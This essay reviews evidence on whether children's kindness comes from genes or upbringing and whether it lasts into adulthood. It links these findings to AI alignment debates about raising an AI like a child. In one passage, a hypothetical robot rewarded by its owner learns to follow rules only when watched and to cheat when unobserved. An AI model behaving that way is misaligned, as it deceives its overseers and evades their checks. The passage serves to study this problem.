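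### Separating genes from homes

The twin correlations that give a trait's heritability also show how much the home matters. Let A be the heritability. Let C be the part of the differences between children that comes from the shared environment, which means anything other than genes that makes children in one family alike, such as a warm mother. Identical twins should then correlate at A + C, and fraternal twins at ½A + C. If I and F stand for those two correlations, solving for the unknowns gives

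A = 2(I − F)

C = 2F − I

The rest, 1 − I, is whatever makes identical twins differ, which researchers call the non-shared environment. It includes experiences that only one twin had, such as a friendship or an illness, as well as measurement error.

For *The prosocial personality and its facets* (Knafo-Noam, Uzefovsky and colleagues, 2015), Israeli mothers rated their seven-year-old twins on prosocial behaviour (voluntary acts intended to benefit others) and on related feelings and attitudes. One group of questions, labelled kindness, covered a friendly outlook on others and pleasure in their happiness. Identical twins' scores on these questions correlated at 0.81 and fraternal twins' at 0.60. Heritability is therefore 2 × (0.81 − 0.60), or 0.42. The shared environment accounts for 2 × 0.60 − 0.81, or 0.39, which leaves 0.19 for the non-shared environment. A fuller statistical model gave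 0.47, 0.35 and 0.18 respectively.

The same arithmetic gives an impossible result for sharing. The correlations were 0.72 for identical twins and 0.19 for fraternal twins, which would make heritability 1.06, or more than 100 per cent of the differences. This may be due to chance, since the analysis had only 57 identical and 108 fraternal pairs. Some genes may also have an effect only in combination, and fraternal twins seldom share a whole combination. Or mothers may exaggerate the contrast between fraternal twins once they see one of them as "the generous one". The researchers' model had a shared-environment effect of zero and a heritability of 0.67 for sharing. They also found no effect of the shared home on helping or empathic concern. A single prosocial tendency seemed to underlie all the answers, and its heritability was 0.69.

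### How the balance changes with age

The largest such study, *Prosocial behavior from early to middle childhood* (Knafo and Plomin, 2006), suggests that the home matters a good deal at first. It used parents' ratings of 9,424 pairs of twins at ages two, three, four and seven. At two, the shared environment accounted for 47 per cent of the differences between children's ratings and genes for 32 per cent. By seven, the shared environment had fallen to 3 per cent and genes had risen to 61 per cent. Teachers' ratings at seven showed largely the same pattern, with a large effect from genes and very little from the shared home.

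Some of the fall in the shared environment's effect may come from the ratings. A mother who thinks well of all small children will rate both twins highly at two, and the method counts her generosity as an effect of the shared environment. But other samples show a similar decline. Hur and Rushton (2007), in *Genetic and environmental contributions to prosocial behaviour*, describe a study by Jane Scourfield and colleagues of 619 pairs aged 5 to 16, in which the shared environment accounted for 30 per cent of the differences among the younger children and none among the older ones. In Hur and Rushton's own sample of 514 South Korean pairs, the correlation between fraternal twins was 0.36 at age two and only 0.03 between seven and nine, while the correlation between identical twins was 0.63 at both ages. With so few pairs the trend was not statistically significant, and the best-fitting model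 put heritability at 55 per cent throughout.

At seven, brothers and sisters are barely more alike in kindness than their genes predict. This is some evidence against the idea that parents instil a lasting kindness early on. If they did, and some did it better than others, growing up in the same home should make siblings noticeably more alike.

Parents may still matter in ways these figures don't show. Favouritism counts as non-shared environment, and so does praise that one twin takes to heart and the other ignores. A cheerful child may also draw more warmth from everyone she meets, and since her identical twin draws it too, the method counts the effect of that warmth as genetic. In a companion paper, *Parental discipline and affection and children's prosocial behavior* (2006), Knafo and Plomin examined the links between parenting and kindness directly. Children of harsher parents were less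 prosocial, but mostly for genetic reasons, as one would expect if difficult children provoke harshness or inherit their bad temper from their parents. The link between parents' warmth and children's kindness ran mainly through the shared environment. Warmth is therefore a better candidate than harshness for a real parental influence on kindness.

### Ratings, games and DNA

Estimates of how heritable kindness is are much lower when researchers use a single experiment instead of ratings by parents or teachers. *Genetic and environmental influences on structure of the social brain in childhood* contrasts the usual estimates for seven-year-olds, 60 to 69 per cent, with an experiment that gave children aged seven to nine a chance to compensate someone and found no significant influence of either genes or the shared home. Estimates are also low for adults in the trust game, in which one player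 sends money to another, the sum grows, and the recipient decides how much to return. *Oxytocin and Vasopressin Receptor Gene Polymorphisms*, a review of genetic research, reports twin studies by David Cesarini and colleagues that put heritability in this game at about 10 per cent in the United States and 20 per cent in Sweden.

A single game is a poor measure of a lasting disposition. Bad luck and passing moods make even identical twins differ, which lowers the estimate of heritability. Parents' ratings draw on years of observation, but they can make the estimate too high, because a parent who knows that two children are identical may describe them as more alike than they are. Hur and Rushton thought this unlikely in Korea, where the mothers were not certain whether their twins were identical or fraternal.

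The results also depend on which kind act researchers study. According to *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior*, recent work finds a genetic contribution to young children's concern and comforting but none to their sharing, cooperation and helping. That conflicts with the Israeli mothers' ratings, in which sharing was among the more heritable traits.

Newer studies use DNA from unrelated people instead of comparing twins. They test whether people who share slightly more genetic variants also behave slightly more alike. Using this method on 10,713 participants in an American study of health and retirement, Primes and Fieder (2018), in *Real-life helping behaviours in North America*, estimated the heritability of helping at 11 per cent. *Genetic and phenotypic heterogeneity in early neurodevelopmental traits* reports estimates below 4 per cent for every trait it examined in young Norwegian children,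 including prosocial behaviour. These methods miss the effects of rare variants and combinations of genes, so their estimates are closer to a minimum. Even so, the gap between these estimates and those from twin studies is large, and nobody has fully explained it. *Genome-wide association studies of infant and toddler temperament* reports the same gap for toddlers' sociability.

Genes probably account for a substantial part of why some children are reliably kinder than others, though the 61 per cent figure applies only to parents' ratings at one age. Heritability also leaves out whatever people have in common. Nearly everyone has ten fingers because of their genes, but the heritability of finger number is low because most of the differences between adults come from accidents. Similarly, children's capacity to care about others might come from genes they all share, and a twin study would not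 detect it. Twin studies can therefore understate how much of kindness is inherited, even when they overstate how much of the difference between children is genetic.

### Children who feel little guilt

If upbringing depends on something in the child, it should fail more often in children who have less of it. Psychologists use the term callous-unemotional traits for low guilt, low empathy and shallow feeling. According to *Links Between Callous-Unemotional Behaviors and Prosociality in Early Childhood*, the negative correlation between these traits and kindness is often only moderate, so they are not simply its reverse. But a child who feels nothing when her brother cries lacks the feeling that Hoffman's explanations were supposed to arouse.

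Essi Viding and colleagues (2005) used teachers' ratings of seven-year-olds from 3,687 pairs of British twins. They found that genes accounted for about 67 per cent of the gap between children with very high callous-unemotional scores and the average child, and they detected no effect of the shared home. They then compared badly behaved children who were also callous with those who were not. Genes accounted for about 81 per cent of the gap in antisocial behaviour between the callous group and the average child, but only about 30 per cent for the other group, where the shared environment also mattered.

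The usual discipline works less well on callous children. David Hawes and Mark Dadds (2005) trained the parents of 56 young boys with serious conduct problems. The callous boys improved less than the others. They also responded less to time-outs and showed less emotion about them.

Adoption provides a better test of what a parent can do, because the adoptive mother did not supply the child's genes. Luke Hyde and colleagues (2016) studied 561 families who had adopted a baby soon after birth. They asked the biological mothers about their history of severe antisocial behaviour, such as violence and theft. When the children were 18 months old, the researchers observed how much positive reinforcement, such as praise, the adoptive mothers gave them. At 27 months, they measured early signs of callousness in the children, such as seeming to feel no guilt after misbehaving.

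Adopted children whose biological mothers had been more antisocial showed more signs of callousness, despite having little or no contact with them. Children whose adoptive mothers gave more positive reinforcement showed fewer signs. The biological mother's history predicted callousness when the adoptive mother gave little positive reinforcement, but hardly did when she gave a lot.

Hyde's and Viding's findings can both be right, even though adoptive mothers made a difference in Hyde's and the shared home seemed to make none in Viding's. If a warm home cancels an inherited risk, identical twins in that home stay alike, because they carry the same risk and benefit equally. Fraternal twins may differ in their risk, in which case the home helps only one of them. Researchers using the twin method would then find identical twins more alike than fraternal ones and attribute the difference to genes,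 even though it depended on the home.

This is some of the most encouraging evidence for the upbringing comparison. Praise added little to the kindness of toddlers who were already helpful, but it may do more for children who inherit less of a tendency toward kindness. However, the evidence is correlational, and pleasant toddlers are easier to praise, so the children's behavior may have led to the praise. Antisocial women may also have smoked or drunk more during pregnancy, which would affect the child independently of genes. Because the children were barely two, the study cannot show whether a well-praised toddler with a high inherited risk has a conscience at fifteen.

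### What genes can and cannot specify

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought findings like these contradicted shard theory. In *The heritability of human values* (2022), he argued that under the theory, genes specify only a few simple reward circuits and experience shapes the rest. Heritability should then fall as a child grows up, but in Knafo and Plomin's twins it nearly doubled. Miller also cited brain scans showing heritable differences in structure throughout the cortex, which shard theorists had described as initially more or less random.

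Pope was surprised that anyone read shard theory as a blank-slate view. In his reply to Miller, he guessed that genes explain about half of the differences between people in a typical trait, including values. That is close to the 49 per cent average that Tinca Polderman and colleagues (2015) calculated from half a century of twin studies. Pope said that shard theory was about how genes get their influence and did not predict a particular level of heritability, although it probably ruled out extreme genetic determinism.

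Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose work on the brain inspired much of shard theory, explained in the same discussion why heritability might rise with age. If two people inherit similar reward circuits, similar things please them. As small children, they do whatever their families do. As they get older, they meet more people and ideas, and keep the ones they find rewarding. They become more alike, although both learned everything from experience. For example, a girl who gets unusual pleasure from other people's delight may show little sign of it at two, but by seven she has found friends and games that provide it.

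Turner's reply rests on an argument he had made a few months earlier in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). Before training an AI to value trees, engineers cannot write a program that looks inside it and counts the trees it believes exist, because its concept of a tree has not formed yet and nobody can predict where in the network it will form. The genome likewise cannot specify a circuit that fires whenever a person thinks about helping a friend, because the concept of a friend forms later, and in different cells in different people. It can specify a circuit attached to something with a predictable location, such as the nerves from the eye, so a crude detector for cute faces, wired to produce reward, would be possible.

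Turner doubted that the genome gets round this problem by aiming at a place in the brain where a learned concept settles in roughly everyone. The brains of people born blind organise themselves very differently, so a circuit aimed at the usual location of the concept "person" would miss it, yet blind people care about others. He put the chance that genes directly reach several thoughts of this sort at about 3 per cent.

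Miller replied that nobody can trace how thousands of genes build a finger either, and he called Turner's case an argument from a failure of imagination. He argued that genes only need to start a process of growth that, in a normal environment, reliably produces a useful adaptation, and that they never need to read an adult brain. Turner agreed with much of this. He wrote that evolution could and did select genes that make minds care more about their own group, but that it could not do so by encoding that concern directly in the brain.

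A commenter on Turner's essay suggested how genes might still influence reactions to learned ideas. Older parts of the brain already control fear and bodily arousal, and newer parts learn to predict what the older parts will do. The thought of an armed stranger therefore becomes connected to the fear system without the genome having to locate that thought in the brain. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this possibility but asked for evidence that it extends to abstract concepts.

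Kindness could be highly heritable and still be learned. Mathematical ability is heritable even though no ancestor needed algebra, so genes can evidently influence a skill by changing how a brain learns. Miller's evidence therefore weakens the upbringing comparison more than it weakens shard theory's account of learning. If children with different inborn rewards learn different values in similar homes, the effect of an upbringing depends heavily on the reward system. Byrnes estimated that describing the reward system might take thousands of lines of code, far fewer than the millions or billions he thought an adult's desires would need, but far more than a liking for sugar would need.

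### Kindness as an accident of primate history

Yudkowsky and Soares think that what children bring to their upbringing is both essential and improbable. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, from the online companion to their book, they guess at where it came from. Early humans lived in groups of rivals and allies whose behavior they needed to predict. Brains are hard to predict, but each of these primates had a similar one in its own head. They evolved to use that brain as a model, working out another's next move by imagining being in that position. Someone who sees a rock fall on another person's toe winces because the model uses some of the same machinery that registers the observer's own pain.

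Yudkowsky and Soares argue that kindness to strangers needed further luck. Human ancestors formed friendships and families before they could reason explicitly about kinship and alliances, so they evolved warm feelings that served the same purpose. These feelings were imprecise and grew into a general goodwill. A species that was good at arithmetic before it became sociable might instead have evolved instincts that precisely distinguished a relative who shares half its genes from one who shares an eighth, and felt nothing for anyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares think culture also played a part. They believe slavery ended largely because of the Christian belief that all souls are equal before God, and they doubt that humanity would have reached the same point whatever its history.

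Soares argues in *Niceness is unnatural* that kindness spread among human ancestors because it helped them win trust and raise more children, but that other traits could have had the same effect. An animal could be scrupulously honest without caring about anyone, or its intentions could be so easy to read that nobody needed to trust it. Even species that did evolve to care could differ in how long their patience lasts, which kinds of cheating anger them and how they guard against fakers. Those differences could add up to something that no human would recognise as niceness.

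This is why they expect that raising an AI like a child would fail. In the companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point to the Soviet attempt to produce a perfectly selfless New Soviet Man. They argue that if a whole state's education and propaganda could not make people selfless against their nature, a kindergarten will not instill human nature in an AI that lacks it.

Callous-unemotional children are a small natural test of this claim. They have human brains and often ordinary parents, yet a modest inherited difference makes familiar lessons much less effective, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares. Hyde's study is some evidence against their view, since plenty of praise from adoptive mothers seemed to make up for part of what was missing. But even these children share nearly all of their inheritance with everyone else, so their recovery is weak evidence about a mind that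 shares none of it.

The claim that kindness was an accident is harder to test. Soares himself gives the best reason to doubt it. People are good at spotting those who only pretend to care, and sociopaths have not taken over the population, so real concern for others may be a reliably useful trait that would evolve more than once. Other animals provide some evidence. Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason (2011) found that rats learned to free a trapped companion, but rats and humans may have inherited the tendency from the same ancestor. Parrots are more informative, because their line separated from that of mammals over 300 million years ago. Désirée Brucks and Auguste von Bayern (2020) gave African grey parrots tokens that only a neighbouring bird could exchange for food, and the parrots handed tokens to the neighbour without getting anything in return. Blue-headed macaws in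 the same experiment hardly did so. Helpfulness has apparently evolved more than once, though not in every clever, sociable species.

In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes argues that a brain that models others on itself doesn't automatically empathize with them. He says that one's own happiness and someone else's are not very similar situations, and that brains easily attach different feelings to situations that are much more alike. A chess player can understand exactly why her opponent is miserable and still enjoy it. If he is right, the leaking-model explanation is wrong or incomplete, and people need more specific machinery to care about each other. Kindness would be no less dependent on human biology.

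### A reward that never stops

Byrnes proposes in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025) that this machinery is an innate "approval reward". Suppose a man and a woman called Zoe are talking and paying attention to each other. He feels good if she seems pleased and bad if she seems annoyed, so he comes to want her to like him and what he does. The reward then spreads to similar situations, including ones in which Zoe is far away and he only imagines what she would think. Byrnes suspects that this happens thousands of times a day in most people, often when they are alone.

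Approval reward would explain why children do not simply learn to behave well in front of their parents. Byrnes imagines an owner who secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows a rule. He expects the robot to come to want the owner to notice it following rules, and to cheat whenever the owner cannot see it. Unlike the button, approval reward responds to thoughts as well as behaviour, because it is inside the same brain. For example, a girl who plans to eat her flatmate's half of the cake feels a little of the shame she would feel if someone she admired could see the plan.

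On this view, the woman of thirty is kind because her brain still rewards her for it. The praise she received at three may have mattered less than the fact that the people she has admired since then also approve of kindness. Approval reward depends on whom a person looks up to now, whereas the simulated learner kept a copy of one caregiver's standards and went on rewarding itself by them after the caregiver had left.

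The two accounts disagree about what happens when a person reflects. Turner's diamond-loving AI protects its love of diamonds, because losing that love would mean fewer diamonds. Byrnes thinks that human values have no such general protection. In his view, people mostly want to have whatever desires would impress their friends and idols, so a person whose friends admire people who change their minds can be proud of changing hers. Kindness would then survive reflection in a person whose heroes are kind, but she might lose it if her heroes changed.

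Approval reward is a hypothesis. Byrnes attributes it to small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, but nobody has identified the circuit. A wish for approval also can't explain all of children's kindness, because the two-year-olds whose pupils shrank when someone else helped an adult had earned no credit. Byrnes allows for a separate "sympathy reward", in which another person's relief is pleasant in itself. Both rewards might be weak in callous-unemotional children, which would explain why ordinary discipline affects them less and why a great deal of praise might still work.

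### Trained once or rewarded for life

In most studies, kindness that training has made stable looks the same as kindness that depends on constant reward. The usual test of internalisation is to remove the audience, but Byrnes expects an imagined audience to be enough to sustain the reward-dependent kind, so this test cannot distinguish them. Better evidence would come from changing whose approval a person cares about and seeing whether they stay kind.

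People choose their friends, so a generous man who joins a ruthless firm may already have been losing interest in generosity. Universities that assign roommates by lottery and armies that assign recruits to units avoid this problem. Researchers could measure how much students give anonymously, place them at random among people who admire generosity or despise it, and measure again after a year. If kindness is a stable value, their giving should change little, and least in those whose early training was strongest. If it depends on current approval, their giving should move towards what their new companions admire, and move back when the group breaks up. The researchers would also have to ask whom each student looks up to, because a student who still wants to please a dead grandmother may be giving for her approval. Byrnes would find it hard to explain a student who no longer admires anybody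 who values kindness but goes on giving in secret for years.

Brain injuries come closer to switching off the reward itself. Adults with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes often become inconsiderate and irresponsible, even though they can still explain how one ought to behave. Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999) described two people whose damage occurred before they were 16 months old. They also behaved badly, but they had never learned to reason properly about right and wrong. So adults seem to keep their knowledge of moral rules after losing whatever made them act on it. This fits the idea that good conduct needs a signal that keeps working, but the injury could equally have destroyed a value stored in the same place.

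Comparing identical twins could also help show whether early training lasts, because genes cannot explain why one twin is kinder than the other. Suppose a mother praised one twin more in infancy, and both then grew up with the same friends and teachers. The favoured twin should still be kinder years later if early training lasts, but the gap should close if kindness needs continual reward. Knafo and Plomin found that the non-shared environment contributed mainly to change between ages two and seven and little to continuity, so the early differences between identical twins mostly did not last. Random errors in the parents' ratings would produce some of the same pattern, since an error made at two does not usually recur at seven.

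## Whether childhood kindness lasts into adulthood

Unrelated children differ in their genes as well as their experiences, so differences in kindness between them may last longer than those between identical twins. Few researchers have measured kindness in young children and then followed them for decades to find out. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* reports that toddlers' ranking by kindness stayed fairly stable between 18 months and three years, and that the kinder toddlers had fewer callous-unemotional traits at seven. These findings stop at age seven, so they don't show whether the differences last into adulthood.

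### Thirty-two preschoolers

The best-known long study began in the late 1970s, when the psychologist Nancy Eisenberg and a colleague observed 37 children aged four and five in three preschool classes. Eisenberg only later decided to follow them up, and kept 32 of them in the study. *Consistency and Development of Prosocial Dispositions* (Eisenberg, Guthrie and colleagues, 1999) describes what they were like up to the age of 23 or 24.

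Observers had watched each child for at least 70 two-minute spells over several weeks. They recorded sharing when a child gave up something she already had, and noted whether another child had asked for it. Unprompted sharing was rare: the average child did it 0.023 times per spell, or about twice over the whole observation period.

When the children were between 9 and 12, the researchers paid each of them eight nickels, showed them a poster of poor children and left them alone with a collecting can that already held some money. In their teens, as they were leaving with their pay, the participants were given extra questionnaires and a stamped envelope to post them back if they chose. Those who had shared most freely in preschool tended to give more nickels and, at 17 or 18, to complete more of the extra questionnaires. They also described themselves as more sympathetic at most ages from 13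 to 22, and their friends described them the same way when the participants were between 19 and 24. Some of these links were only marginally significant.

Children who had shared when asked, or who had helped unprompted with small things, were hardly any kinder later than other children. Eisenberg had found in other studies that preschoolers who often give in to requests tend to be unassertive, so other children ask them for things more often. Giving up a toy because someone insists may therefore reveal little about whether a child cares about others.

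Eisenberg and colleagues also tested what might explain the link between early and later kindness. Sympathy at 15 to 18 statistically accounted for much of the link between sharing in preschool and how considerate the participants said they were at 19 to 24. Helpfulness in the teens did not explain the link between early sharing and later sympathy. This suggests that the children continued to care about other people and act on it, as one would expect if they had a value and not merely a habit of sharing. The evidence is thin, though. Only one of six versions of the analysis passed the strictest test at the usual level of significance, and all of them relied on people's descriptions of themselves. The link between sympathy in the teens and considerateness in adulthood may therefore reflect a lasting wish to sound kind.

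One correlation in the study, between unprompted kindness in preschool and impulsiveness at 19 or 20, was −0.40, with a margin of error from about −0.06 to −0.66. With 32 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 in either direction to be statistically significant. Small studies tend to overestimate correlations, because weak ones rarely reach that threshold and those that do are often inflated by chance. The group was also unusual, since 30 of the 32 were white and their parents averaged 16 or 17 years of education.

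In *Antecedents, Correlates, and Sequelae of Children's Empathy-related and Prosocial Responding*, Eisenberg (2017) followed the same group to age 31 or 32. The early sharers still described themselves as more helpful, and friends still rated them as more sympathetic. By then, those who had shared on request also described themselves as kind, but they referred less often to other people's needs when reasoning about moral dilemmas in their late twenties and early thirties.

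### Larger samples

Much bigger studies exist for agreeableness, the trait closest to kindness in most personality questionnaires. It covers warmth, consideration and willingness to cooperate. Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio (2000) pooled 152 studies of how well people keep their rank on personality traits in general, and found that rank is least stable in childhood. Over about seven years, the average correlation was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years and 0.64 at around thirty. Wiebke Bleidorn and colleagues (2022) analysed newer studies covering more than 178,000 people and also found that rank becomes more stable through early life, with stability levelling off at about 25.

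Over longer periods the correlations can almost disappear. Sarah Hampson and Lewis Goldberg (2006) traced 799 people in Hawaii whose primary-school teachers had rated their personalities about 40 years earlier. The teachers' ratings of agreeableness correlated at only about 0.08 with how agreeable the former pupils rated themselves in middle age. The correlation for extraversion was 0.29, so the teachers had noticed at least one trait that lasted better than kindness.

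A correlation of 0.3 between childhood and adult kindness is a reasonable assumption, perhaps a generous one. Suppose children's scores on a test of kindness follow a bell curve. The kindest third score at least 0.43 standard deviations above average, and their mean score is 1.09 above. With a correlation of 0.3, a child with that mean score has an expected adult score of 0.3 × 1.09, or 0.33 standard deviations above average, slightly below the 0.43 needed to stay in the top third. But adult scores vary around the expected score by √(1 − 0.3²), or 0.95 standard deviations, so many of these children will still be in the top third as adults.

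Of 100 children in the kindest third, 46 are still in the kindest third as adults, compared with 33 if childhood kindness made no difference. About 22 have dropped into the least kind third. With a correlation of 0.4, 50 of the 100 would stay in the kindest third, and with the Hawaiian figure, 37 would.

Poor measurement makes these figures too low. Two acts of sharing are a very rough guide to a child's character, and a teacher may judge a pupil's pleasantness differently from how the pupil judges himself in middle age. The usual correction assumes that the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. A measure's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people. If both reliabilities were 0.6, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.6), or 0.3.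 With a true correlation of 0.5, 55 of the 100 kindest children would still be in the kindest third as adults.

### What keeps people in their places

Even a high correlation would not show whether anyone had taught these children to be kind. Eisenberg's group named inherited temperament and consistent upbringing as likely reasons for the stability they found, but could not separate the two. A kind girl also tends to find kind friends, who expect her to keep being kind.

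In Eisenberg's later results, participants whose mothers had reported being warm and giving reasons when they disciplined their children were rated as more sympathetic by their friends at 25 to 32. Most of the links between parenting and adult sympathy held after the researchers allowed for how sympathetic the participants had been earlier. Richard Koestner, Carol Franz and Joel Weinberger (1990) similarly found that how parents treated their children at five predicted the children's empathic concern at 31, and the father's involvement in caring for the child was the best predictor. But warm parents also pass on whatever genes made them warm, so genes may explain some of these links.

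Low stability wouldn't prove that training had failed either, since a school that helped only its meanest pupils would greatly change how its pupils rank in kindness. Choosing at random which children receive training is a better way to test its effect. Random choice spreads genes, parents and temperament about evenly across the trained and untrained groups, so a lasting difference between them must come from the training.

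### A year with a mentor

In 2011, economists in Germany had an opportunity to do this. A charity called Baloo and You matches primary-school children with volunteers, mostly university students, who spend an afternoon a week with them for up to a year. They might cook, go to the zoo or just talk. Kosse, Deckers and colleagues recruited 590 children aged about seven or eight in Bonn and Cologne, all from families with a low income, little education or a single parent (*The Formation of Prosociality*, 2018 working paper, final version 2020). Of these families, 212 were chosen by lottery and offered a mentor.

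The researchers measured kindness before the programme, soon after it and two years later. Children divided "stars", which they could exchange for toys, between themselves and an unknown child. In one version, the other child lived in Africa and had parents who were ill, dead or too poor to keep the child. The researchers passed the toys on through charities, so the children's choices had real consequences. The children also said how much they trusted other people, and their mothers answered questions such as whether the child was kind to younger children. The interviewers didn't know which children had been offered the programme.

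Soon after the programme, the children in the mentoring group scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on the combined measure than those whose families had no offer of a mentor. The average child in the mentoring group scored above about 61 per cent of the children without an offer. The mentoring group had also caught up with a comparison group from better-off homes. About 26 per cent of the families offered a mentor never got one, mostly because there were too few mentors. If the offer alone had no effect, the effect on children who had a mentor was 0.27 / 0.74, or about 0.37 standard deviations. Two years later, the mentoring group still scored higher than the children without an offer. CrimeSolutions, a website where the US Department of Justice reviews such programmes, rates the two-year effect as small.

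Part of the gain was in trust, which made up a third of the combined measure and is not kindness in the ordinary sense. A child can believe that strangers mean well without wanting to do anything for them. The children did give away more stars, but their mothers' reports of everyday behaviour improved by too little to rule out chance. Kosse and colleagues suggest that parents' reports are less accurate than decisions with real stakes. That may be true, but the mothers were the only people who saw how the children behaved at home.

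The mentors had not set out to reward generosity. Kosse and colleagues estimate that about 40 per cent of the effect came from spending time with a very kind adult and another 20 per cent from doing more activities together. These shares are less certain than the overall effect, because the offer of a mentor was assigned at random but the mentor's kindness was not. If they are roughly right, children picked up much of their new kindness by watching someone they liked. Reinforcement could still have helped, because a student who spent an afternoon with a child every week had many chances to smile when the child was kind.

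About four years after the programme ended, some of the same researchers tested the children's honesty. *Malleability of Preferences for Honesty* (Abeler, Falk and Kosse, 2021) describes the experiment. Each child, now about twelve, silently guessed what number a die would show, rolled it and reported whether the guess was right. Reporting a correct guess earned €2.50, more than half of the average child's weekly pocket money. Nobody else could know what the child had guessed, so nobody could catch a child lying.

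Researchers can still estimate how many lied, because only one guess in six should be right. If 60 of 100 children claim success, about 17 guessed correctly, so about 43 of the other 83, or 52 per cent, must have lied. By this reasoning, 58 per cent of the control group and 44 per cent of the mentoring group lied. The difference was about as large as the one between boys and girls.

This is some of the best evidence that a good influence in childhood can outlast the person who provided it. No one was watching the children, and the programme's weekly routine had ended a third of their lives earlier. The evidence comes from the 394 children who remained, about 70 per cent of the two groups, though dropout was similar in both. Mentoring helped most when parents were less warm or less trusting. Similarly, praise from adoptive mothers seemed to help toddlers most when they had a higher inherited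 risk of callousness.

The mentoring study doesn't show whether the mentors instilled a value or gave the children someone to live up to. In Byrnes's account of approval reward, a twelve-year-old girl might report her guess honestly because she can still imagine her mentor's disappointment. Nobody has yet reported how these children treat other people as adults, when they might have employees or tenants.

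### Programmes that changed something else

A programme can change children's moral outlook in a way its designers did not choose. Alexander Cappelen, John List, Anya Samek and Bertil Tungodden (2020) studied children near Chicago who had entered a lottery at three or four. Some won a place in a full-time preschool, the parents of others took a course on helping their children learn, and the rest got neither. At seven or eight, the children took part in experiments about dividing rewards. Those who had been to preschool were more inclined to divide rewards equally, while those whose parents had taken the course put more weight on increasing the total, even if some children then got less than others.

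Both effects lasted for several years, and both are changes in values, since the children applied those values to decisions that no preschool teacher had prepared them for. But it is hard to call one group kinder than the other. An adult who cares about equal shares and one who cares about the total would run a company differently, and each could defend their choices on moral grounds.

Some longer trials have followed people into adulthood, though mainly to see whether they stayed out of trouble. Fast Track, which began in the United States in the early 1990s, selected 891 children who were unusually aggressive in kindergarten. Children in schools randomly assigned to the programme got ten years of help, including lessons in managing anger and making friends, tutoring, and training for their parents. Kenneth Dodge and colleagues (2015) found that 59 per cent of the people in the programme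 had at least one psychiatric or drug problem at age 25, compared with 69 per cent of the others. The programme group also had fewer convictions for violent and drug crimes when the researchers weighted the crimes by severity. Lucy Sorensen, Dodge and colleagues (2016) attributed about a third of the programme's effect on crime to better social skills and self-control, including kinder behaviour, between the ages of 6 and 11.

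The effects of a smaller programme in Montreal lasted even longer. In the 1980s, disruptive boys from poor neighbourhoods spent two years, from about seven to nine, practising social skills and self-control in small groups at school, and their parents also had training. Yann Algan and colleagues (2022) followed the boys to age 39 using official records. Compared with the control group, boys in the programme were more trusting as adolescents and committed fewer crimes as young men. As adults they were more likely to be married and in work, and they earned about 20 per cent more a year.

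These trials show that what adults teach a seven-year-old can still make a difference at 39. They are weaker evidence about kindness. A man may stop hitting people because he has come to care about them or because he has learned that it gets him arrested, and self-control is useful to ruthless people as well as considerate ones. The early training also changed the boys' circumstances, since a boy who behaves better in class may stay in school and get a steady job. He then has good reasons to keep behaving well even if he has kept nothing from the original lessons.

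Well-meant programmes can also do harm. Kosse and colleagues mention Joan McCord's 1978 follow-up of a Massachusetts project in which counsellors visited boys for about five years. Some thirty years later, McCord compared 253 men who had been in the programme with 253 who had not. Most of the men who had been in it remembered it as helpful, and if McCord had only asked how they felt about their counsellors, she would have concluded that it worked. But they were more likely than the other men to have committed a second crime, to show signs of alcoholism and to have died young.

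### Fadeout

People tend to remember the programmes with striking results, so researchers have to include those with unremarkable results to see what usually happens. In *Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts on Social-Emotional and Cognitive Skills*, Hart, Bailey and colleagues pooled 86 randomised trials with 56,662 participants, from infants to adolescents. Each trial measured its effect when the programme ended and at least once afterwards. Cognitive skills here include reading and arithmetic. Social-emotional skills include getting on with other people and managing one's feelings, so they cover kindness along with much else.

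Many educators had hoped that social-emotional effects would last longer than effects on skills such as reading. They reasoned that children who learn to read early lose their advantage once their classmates catch up, but those who learn to make friends can go on making them. Hart and colleagues examined how well a programme's effect at the end predicted its effect later. For example, suppose one programme raises kindness by 0.5 standard deviations and another by 0.1. If 40 per cent of such a difference persists, the first programme's lead should shrink from 0.4 to 0.16 by the next measurement.

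Six to twelve months after the programmes ended, the rate was about the same for both kinds of skill. After one to two years it had fallen for both, and cognitive effects had, if anything, lasted better. Hart and colleagues also found a small effect at follow-up beyond what the initial results predicted, so programmes with small initial effects kept proportionally more of them. Programmes with large initial effects lost the most, possibly because some of those effects came from luck or from practising exactly what the researchers tested.

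Fadeout is evidence against the idea that the effect of a short course in kindness lasts a lifetime, but it does not mean that trained children go back to being unkind. Researchers measure an effect as a gap between two groups, and the gap also closes if the other children catch up. Every child in a programme could therefore still be kinder than before, even after its measured effect has vanished. In the German trial the gap survived, but children in every group became kinder during the two years after the mentoring ended, as children of that age generally do. The mentors may have given their children a head start on something most would have learned anyway.

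Effects sometimes reappear in adulthood. *Childhood Interventions and Life Course Development* (2025), another meta-analysis of randomised trials, estimates the average long-run effect on adult outcomes at about 0.04 standard deviations, which would place the average participant above about 52 per cent of people who had no programme. Programmes with larger initial effects on children's skills did not reliably have larger effects on adults. In a doctoral thesis, Hart concluded that the adult benefits are unlikely to come from lasting social-emotional skills, because the gains in those skills had faded too. Perhaps one skill helps a child learn another before the first one fades. For example, a boy who has learned to sit still may learn to read more easily.

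Most of these programmes were brief additions to a child's life, which limits their use in the upbringing comparison. A weekly lesson for a year is far less than a parent provides, and the child goes home afterwards to the same family and friends. If kindness depends on continual approval from people the child admires, as Byrnes believes, the effects of a short programme should fade once its teachers leave. If it depends on how much early reinforcement a child receives, as shard theorists expect, the effects should also fade, because there was too little reinforcement. Fadeout alone therefore can't show which view is right. The two views differ on whether kindness would last in a child who spent ten years in a kind home and then moved permanently to a cruel one, but no researcher could ethically arrange that.

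### People who rescued Jews

War and persecution have come closer than any experiment could to testing whether childhood kindness lasts when it becomes dangerous. In Nazi-occupied Europe, people who hid Jews risked their own lives and often their families' lives. They usually had to keep it secret, so they could expect little praise, and their governments and many of their neighbours opposed them. If childhood kindness disappears as soon as it becomes dangerous, these people's upbringing should have been no different from other people's.

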